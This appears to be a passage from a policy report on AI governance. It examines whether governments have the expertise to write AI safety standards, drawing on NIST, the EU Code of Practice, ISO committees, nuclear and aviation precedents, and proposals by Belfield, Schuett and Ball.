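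Industry influenced this text too. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations between the first draft and the second. The claim is plausible, since NIST asked for advice and the second draft pays more attention to open models, though lobby groups tend to overstate their successes. The advice on testing is the part most likely to reflect the institute's own expertise. The draft names no individual authors, so outsiders cannot trace a particular recommendation to an official. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the second consultation in March 2025.

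The joint tests are the closest thing in AI to the landing-system trials of 1946. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first one in November 2024 for a new international network of AI institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. For that exercise, government institutes supplied people who could judge whether an answer in Telugu was harmful, a need that an American company might easily have overlooked. The exercises produced advice on testing methods and did not bind any developer.

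The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The AI Office organised the work but appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to write the text. Nine of them led the work on safety and security, and none of the nine worked for a frontier AI company. One of the nine, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up Britain's institute while working as a government adviser. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and other participants could comment on three drafts.

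The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents have a clear origin in government experience. EU rules on medical devices from 2017 give manufacturers two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days to report a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. Legislators put similar deadlines into the AI Act for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Code adapts them for general-purpose models, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It adds a five-day deadline for serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Knowing how companies report accidents helped in writing these deadlines, which required no knowledge of how to train a model.

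Experts' contributions are hardest to trace in the formal standards bodies. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, had 39 participating national members and 26 observers in August 2024. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, partly because so little about the process is public. At many standards bodies, outsiders cannot find out which people or organisations proposed a standard or helped to draft it. That makes it very difficult to work out what share of SC 42's working experts come from government, industry or universities, or to trace a clause to any of them. The face-recognition standard to which NIST's Patrick Grother contributed is a rare exception, but it came from ISO's biometrics committee, not SC 42.

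In Europe, standards matter more because companies can use them to show that they comply with the law. JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes them for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Many are based on ISO and IEC standards, so engineers on SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, can influence what European law requires in practice.

Government scientists have influenced at least one important choice about AI standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out that the international standards on risk management deal mainly with risks to an organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 has been developing a separate European standard on risk management. An official is at least as likely as a company engineer to notice this kind of mismatch between a technical document and a law.

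### The proposal to bring in the AI institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that government institutes should play a much larger part in developing international AI standards. They have technical staff, contacts abroad and links to domestic companies and researchers, and they belong to the state rather than to any firm. National standards bodies mostly lack deep knowledge of AI, so they rely on whoever advises them, which may give industry too much influence.

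The proposal offers three models, which could operate side by side, and rates each one.

| Model | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
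| Institutes advising their countries' members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

In the first model, the institutes would write standards themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. In the third, they would advise their national standards body or get one of their experts nominated to a working group. This third model would be the easiest to arrange because the committee already exists, but ISO typically revises a standard only every five years.

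The ratings are judgements, and the high marks for expertise depend on institutes having enough capable staff to spare. The ratings also do not distinguish between kinds of expertise. Judging by the tests since then, the institutes deserve a high mark for measuring dangerous abilities and a lower one for knowing which safeguards developers could build.

Since 2024, the institutes' network has continued its joint tests, and in December 2025 it took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science, not standards. But in 2026 the White House stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments. This made the institute a less useful partner, because other governments cannot easily adopt a test whose results they are not allowed to see.

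Roberts and Ziosi found that institutes already issue guidance that works much like formal standards. Some interviewees saw this as a problem because companies faced with several overlapping documents have less reason to adopt the official one. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO and similar bodies handle well-established subjects, such as how a company should organise its risk management, while newer institutions write detailed specifications for problems that are still changing. Their case study was bias in language models, so some of their conclusions may not apply to hacking or weapons. Ziosi also helped draft the Code of Practice, and so has first-hand experience of one of these newer processes and perhaps some sympathy for it.

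This division of work would suit what government testers have been able to offer so far. UK AISI could revise a hacking test every few months and leave SC 42 to set rules, which would change more slowly, on who should run such tests and what they should report. The institute would still need developers to hand over their latest models.

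## Since 2023: the dispute over whether the nuclear and aviation models fit AI

The question of who can judge an AI standard is part of a wider dispute over whether nuclear power and aviation are good models for governing AI. Most of the dispute is about the nuclear model, and it often mixes the history of nuclear weapons, which states built and still hold, with that of power reactors, which companies helped to design almost from the start.

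### The case for an agency like the IAEA

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, uses the IAEA and ICAO as precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the nuclear model in more detail. It proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise countries' rules for frontier AI and monitor whether states applied them. The agency would grow out of the network of government AI institutes, starting with joint tests and eventually inspecting data centres. A separate agreement would allow only states with certified regulation to import the most advanced chips.

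Belfield's reasons for choosing the nuclear model are mostly physical. Training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres that only five to ten companies can afford. The chips come from very few suppliers. He notes that each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

An inspector could therefore learn a lot by monitoring chips. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This work requires an understanding of hardware but no experience of training models.

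The proposal depends on frontier models needing ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that it would be much less convincing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers manage without giant data centres. But the fact that AI expertise began in companies does not refute his argument, which doesn't depend on where that expertise began.

### States built the bomb, companies build AI

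Critics think the difference between states and companies matters a great deal. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian translation, argued that states developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while most AI is built by private companies that have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate. The essay added that nuclear material is easier to track, that AI has far more uses, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action.

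The essay also argued that the nuclear order gets too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway.

Writing the same month in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) found the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because in both cases one person holds a great deal of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people might later use to harm millions. But she thinks the analogy is misdirecting AI policy, and she wants to give the US government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

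AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists ten that discuss the IAEA as a model. She names works that make each objection but did not count how many do, so the number she names is only a rough guide to how common each objection is.

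| Difference between AI and nuclear technology | Works that Hatz names |
|---|---|
| Software is harder to monitor or verify | 13 |
| Companies and other non-state actors have a larger role | 7 |
| AI has a very wide range of uses | 5 |
| Countries disagree about the risks | 4 |
| AI develops too fast for institutions to keep up | 2 |

These numbers are minimums because Hatz gives examples, not full lists. They also include a few commentaries from outside her 43. One of the seven works in the second row is Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). Several of the seven make the point as an objection to inspection or control by states, which is a separate question from whether a government's expert could judge a draft standard. Studies of domestic safety regulation address expertise more directly. Some call for regulators to have deep technical knowledge of their own, and Hatz finds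 this group fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear and aviation practice to AI.

Hatz thinks the critics often miss the analogy's purpose. In Hatz's view, learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful, and the radical proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones now. That seems right as a reason to study nuclear history, but anyone designing a committee still has to decide which parts of that history to copy.

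Power reactors are the part of the nuclear field relevant to safety standards. General Electric's engineers set the precedent for reactor containment, and the IAEA's committees now write rules for plants that companies often build and run. The contrast between states and companies is even weaker in aviation, where private inventors and manufacturers did most of the designing. This contrast is a good objection to treating AI like nuclear weapons, but a much weaker objection to a standards committee for AI like ICAO's.

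### Making developers justify their own safety practices

Critics and supporters of the older models mostly agree that governments know less about frontier AI than companies do. One response is for governments to start with broad principles instead of detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends principles such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Each developer would decide how to comply and might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Regulators and independent testers would check the argument. As regulators learned more, they would replace some principles with specific rules.

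The recommendation would limit what a standards committee attempts. Schuett and colleagues considered how specific the requirements should be for each of nine safety practices. For preventing misuse, they suggest that standards bodies set a goal, such as a certain level of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and leave the method to developers. For checking training data, they doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or access to identify the problems, but it is already possible to list the kinds of information developers should report.

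The proposal depends on the claim that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than writing detailed rules for them. But a regulator who couldn't have written a safety case may not notice what the developer left out, as happened to the FAA with the 737 MAX.

Schuett and colleagues would give regulators investigative powers, have them consult outside specialists, and perhaps station some regulators permanently in developers' offices. These measures would do more to fill gaps in regulators' information than gaps in their expertise. But the later international review of the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that assessing a design is easier than producing one, provided that the assessors see the details.

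American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules from in-house experts and later moving towards principles, as Schuett and colleagues note. The Atomic Energy Commission could start with concrete rules partly because it had its own experts from the beginning. But its thyroid limit showed that in-house experts can also set a number too early.

### Licensing private regulators

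Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would hand most of the work to competing private bodies. His scheme is voluntary and works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
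3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke a negligent body's licence.

The main danger is that developers will all choose the most lenient body. Ball's answer is that when a body loses its licence, every developer that it certified loses its legal protection. Developers then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's accident could cost them dearly. Suppose that each client of a lax body has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that leads the commission to revoke the licence. A single client faces a 2% risk of losing its protection this way. If the body has five clients and their accidents are independent, the risk to each is

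1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

But this works only if developers believe the commission will act. If one private body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every leading company to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, so a commission might well hesitate. Ball himself calls the penalty a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

The commission would also have to recognise negligence. Ball would give seats on it to officials such as the heads of NIST and the American AI institute, so his scheme still needs some expertise inside the state. The private bodies would hire partly from AI companies, and he suggests limiting conflicts of interest by making staff sell their shares and capping the proportion who come from industry. Britain's Air Registration Board is an encouraging precedent for industry-based oversight, though it too recruited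 its chief technical officer from a state laboratory.

California has adopted a related idea. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the law, says it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations, under a state agency, to assess AI models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version offered certified developers a defence against some civil claims, much as Ball proposes. Nobody yet knows how many developers will take part.

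An intergovernmental committee would gain less from such a scheme than a domestic regulator would. If governments nominated commission members to the committee, those members would know about AI mainly from the private bodies' reports. Governments could nominate the private bodies' staff instead, but committee members from other countries might ask which companies paid those bodies' fees.

### Building expertise inside the state

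Schuett and colleagues also want governments to urgently build up enough expertise of their own for regulators to assess a safety case without outside help. The AI institutes in Britain and the United States are the main attempts to do this so far.

Ball makes the best case against relying on this. He argues that government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and that regulating AI well will require using AI. A single regulator would attract lobbying from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, and companies may not trust it with their secrets. Legislatures also fail to fund technical agencies they claim to support. Ball's example is the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which often had bipartisan support but had to work with outdated computers and too little money.

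The American AI centre's small budget supports the funding objection. The trust objection has weaker support, given how much Anthropic showed British and American government testers. Ball also concedes that, by most accounts, both institutes hired able people, so he does not treat recruitment as a problem specific to government.

Governments would need their own experts under any of these plans, to read the safety cases or decide whether a private regulator has been negligent. Principles and private bodies might reduce the number of experts they need.

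### The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator

The origin of a field matters less if a state can build expertise in one it did not create. The United Arab Emirates is a good test because it had no nuclear power industry when it set up its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009.

The authority's first director general was William Travers, who had been the most senior career official at the American NRC. Foreign veterans also filled many of the early technical posts, and consulting firms helped with reviews. In December 2010 the authority received an application to build two South Korean reactors at Barakah, and it approved construction in July 2012. It could draw on earlier work, because South Korea was already building reactors of the same design and the Korean regulator had reviewed them.

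The first reactor was due to start in 2017, but the authority did not license it to operate until February 2020, after the operator had taken more time to prepare its staff. By then, about ten years after the authority's founding, most of the authority's workforce was Emirati, but Travers's successor in the top job, Christer Viktorsson, was also a foreign veteran.

IAEA teams reviewed the authority in 2011 and 2015 at the government's invitation and reached broadly favourable conclusions. Such teams examine a regulator's powers, staffing and procedures but do not repeat its safety calculations, so their reports are better evidence that the regulator is well run than that it can catch a reactor designer's mistake.

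### Sorting the cases

The table shows where expertise began separately from whether the state has it now. Expertise counts as beginning outside the state if it formed in companies or in another country.

| | The state has the expertise now | The state has too little of it now |
|---|---|---|
| **Began largely in the state** | The NRC's checks on reactor designs; American knowledge of nuclear weapons | The FAA's knowledge of the 737 MAX's flight controls |
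| **Began largely outside the state** | The Emirates' nuclear regulator; UK AISI's hacking tests of AI models | How to train a frontier model, in Britain, the EU and the United States |

Some of these placements are debatable. American aviation began only partly in the state. UK AISI belongs on the left only for testing, and GCHQ's older expertise helped it. NIST's face-recognition tests are hard to place, since companies write most of the programs but public money paid for much early AI research.

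If where expertise began determined who holds it now, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty. The FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX is evidence that a state can lose the expertise it starts with, and the Emirates and UK AISI are evidence that a state can acquire expertise later. UK AISI's results also weaken the assumption that only those who can build a technology can judge it.

The other two cells fit the original argument better. The NRC benefited from laboratories that began with weapons work, and governments still depend on companies for knowledge of how to train the newest models. A few selected cases can show that where expertise began does not determine the outcome, but they cannot show how much it affects the likelihood of that outcome.

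The Emirates' success is also less encouraging for AI than it looks, because the country hired people whom other governments had trained. Its example shows that a state can import public expertise once another state has built it. Travers was available because the United States had been regulating reactors for decades, and no country has a similar supply of retired frontier AI regulators.

### Pace, secrecy and release

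Some differences between AI and the older fields would remain even if governments had all the experts they wanted. One is pace. The Emirati regulator took about 18 months to review its first construction application. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's computing capacity for AI would grow about sixfold in that time:

3.3^1.5 ≈ 6

The reactor design in July 2012 was still essentially the one that the applicant had submitted in December 2010, whereas an AI developer might have replaced its model several times in that time.

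Even if laws made AI companies disclose as much as reactor companies must, secrecy would still make it difficult for governments to share that information with other countries on a committee. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing safety knowledge about the more complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. The same problem could arise on an AI committee if its American and Chinese members could not explain how to make a safeguard work without revealing how their own country's models were built.

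AI companies can also publish a model's weights, which regulators cannot then recall. With nuclear power, regulators know where every plant is and can order it to shut down if the reactor design turns out to be faulty. A standard for open-weight models has to be ready before release, when the developer may be the only one who has tested the model.
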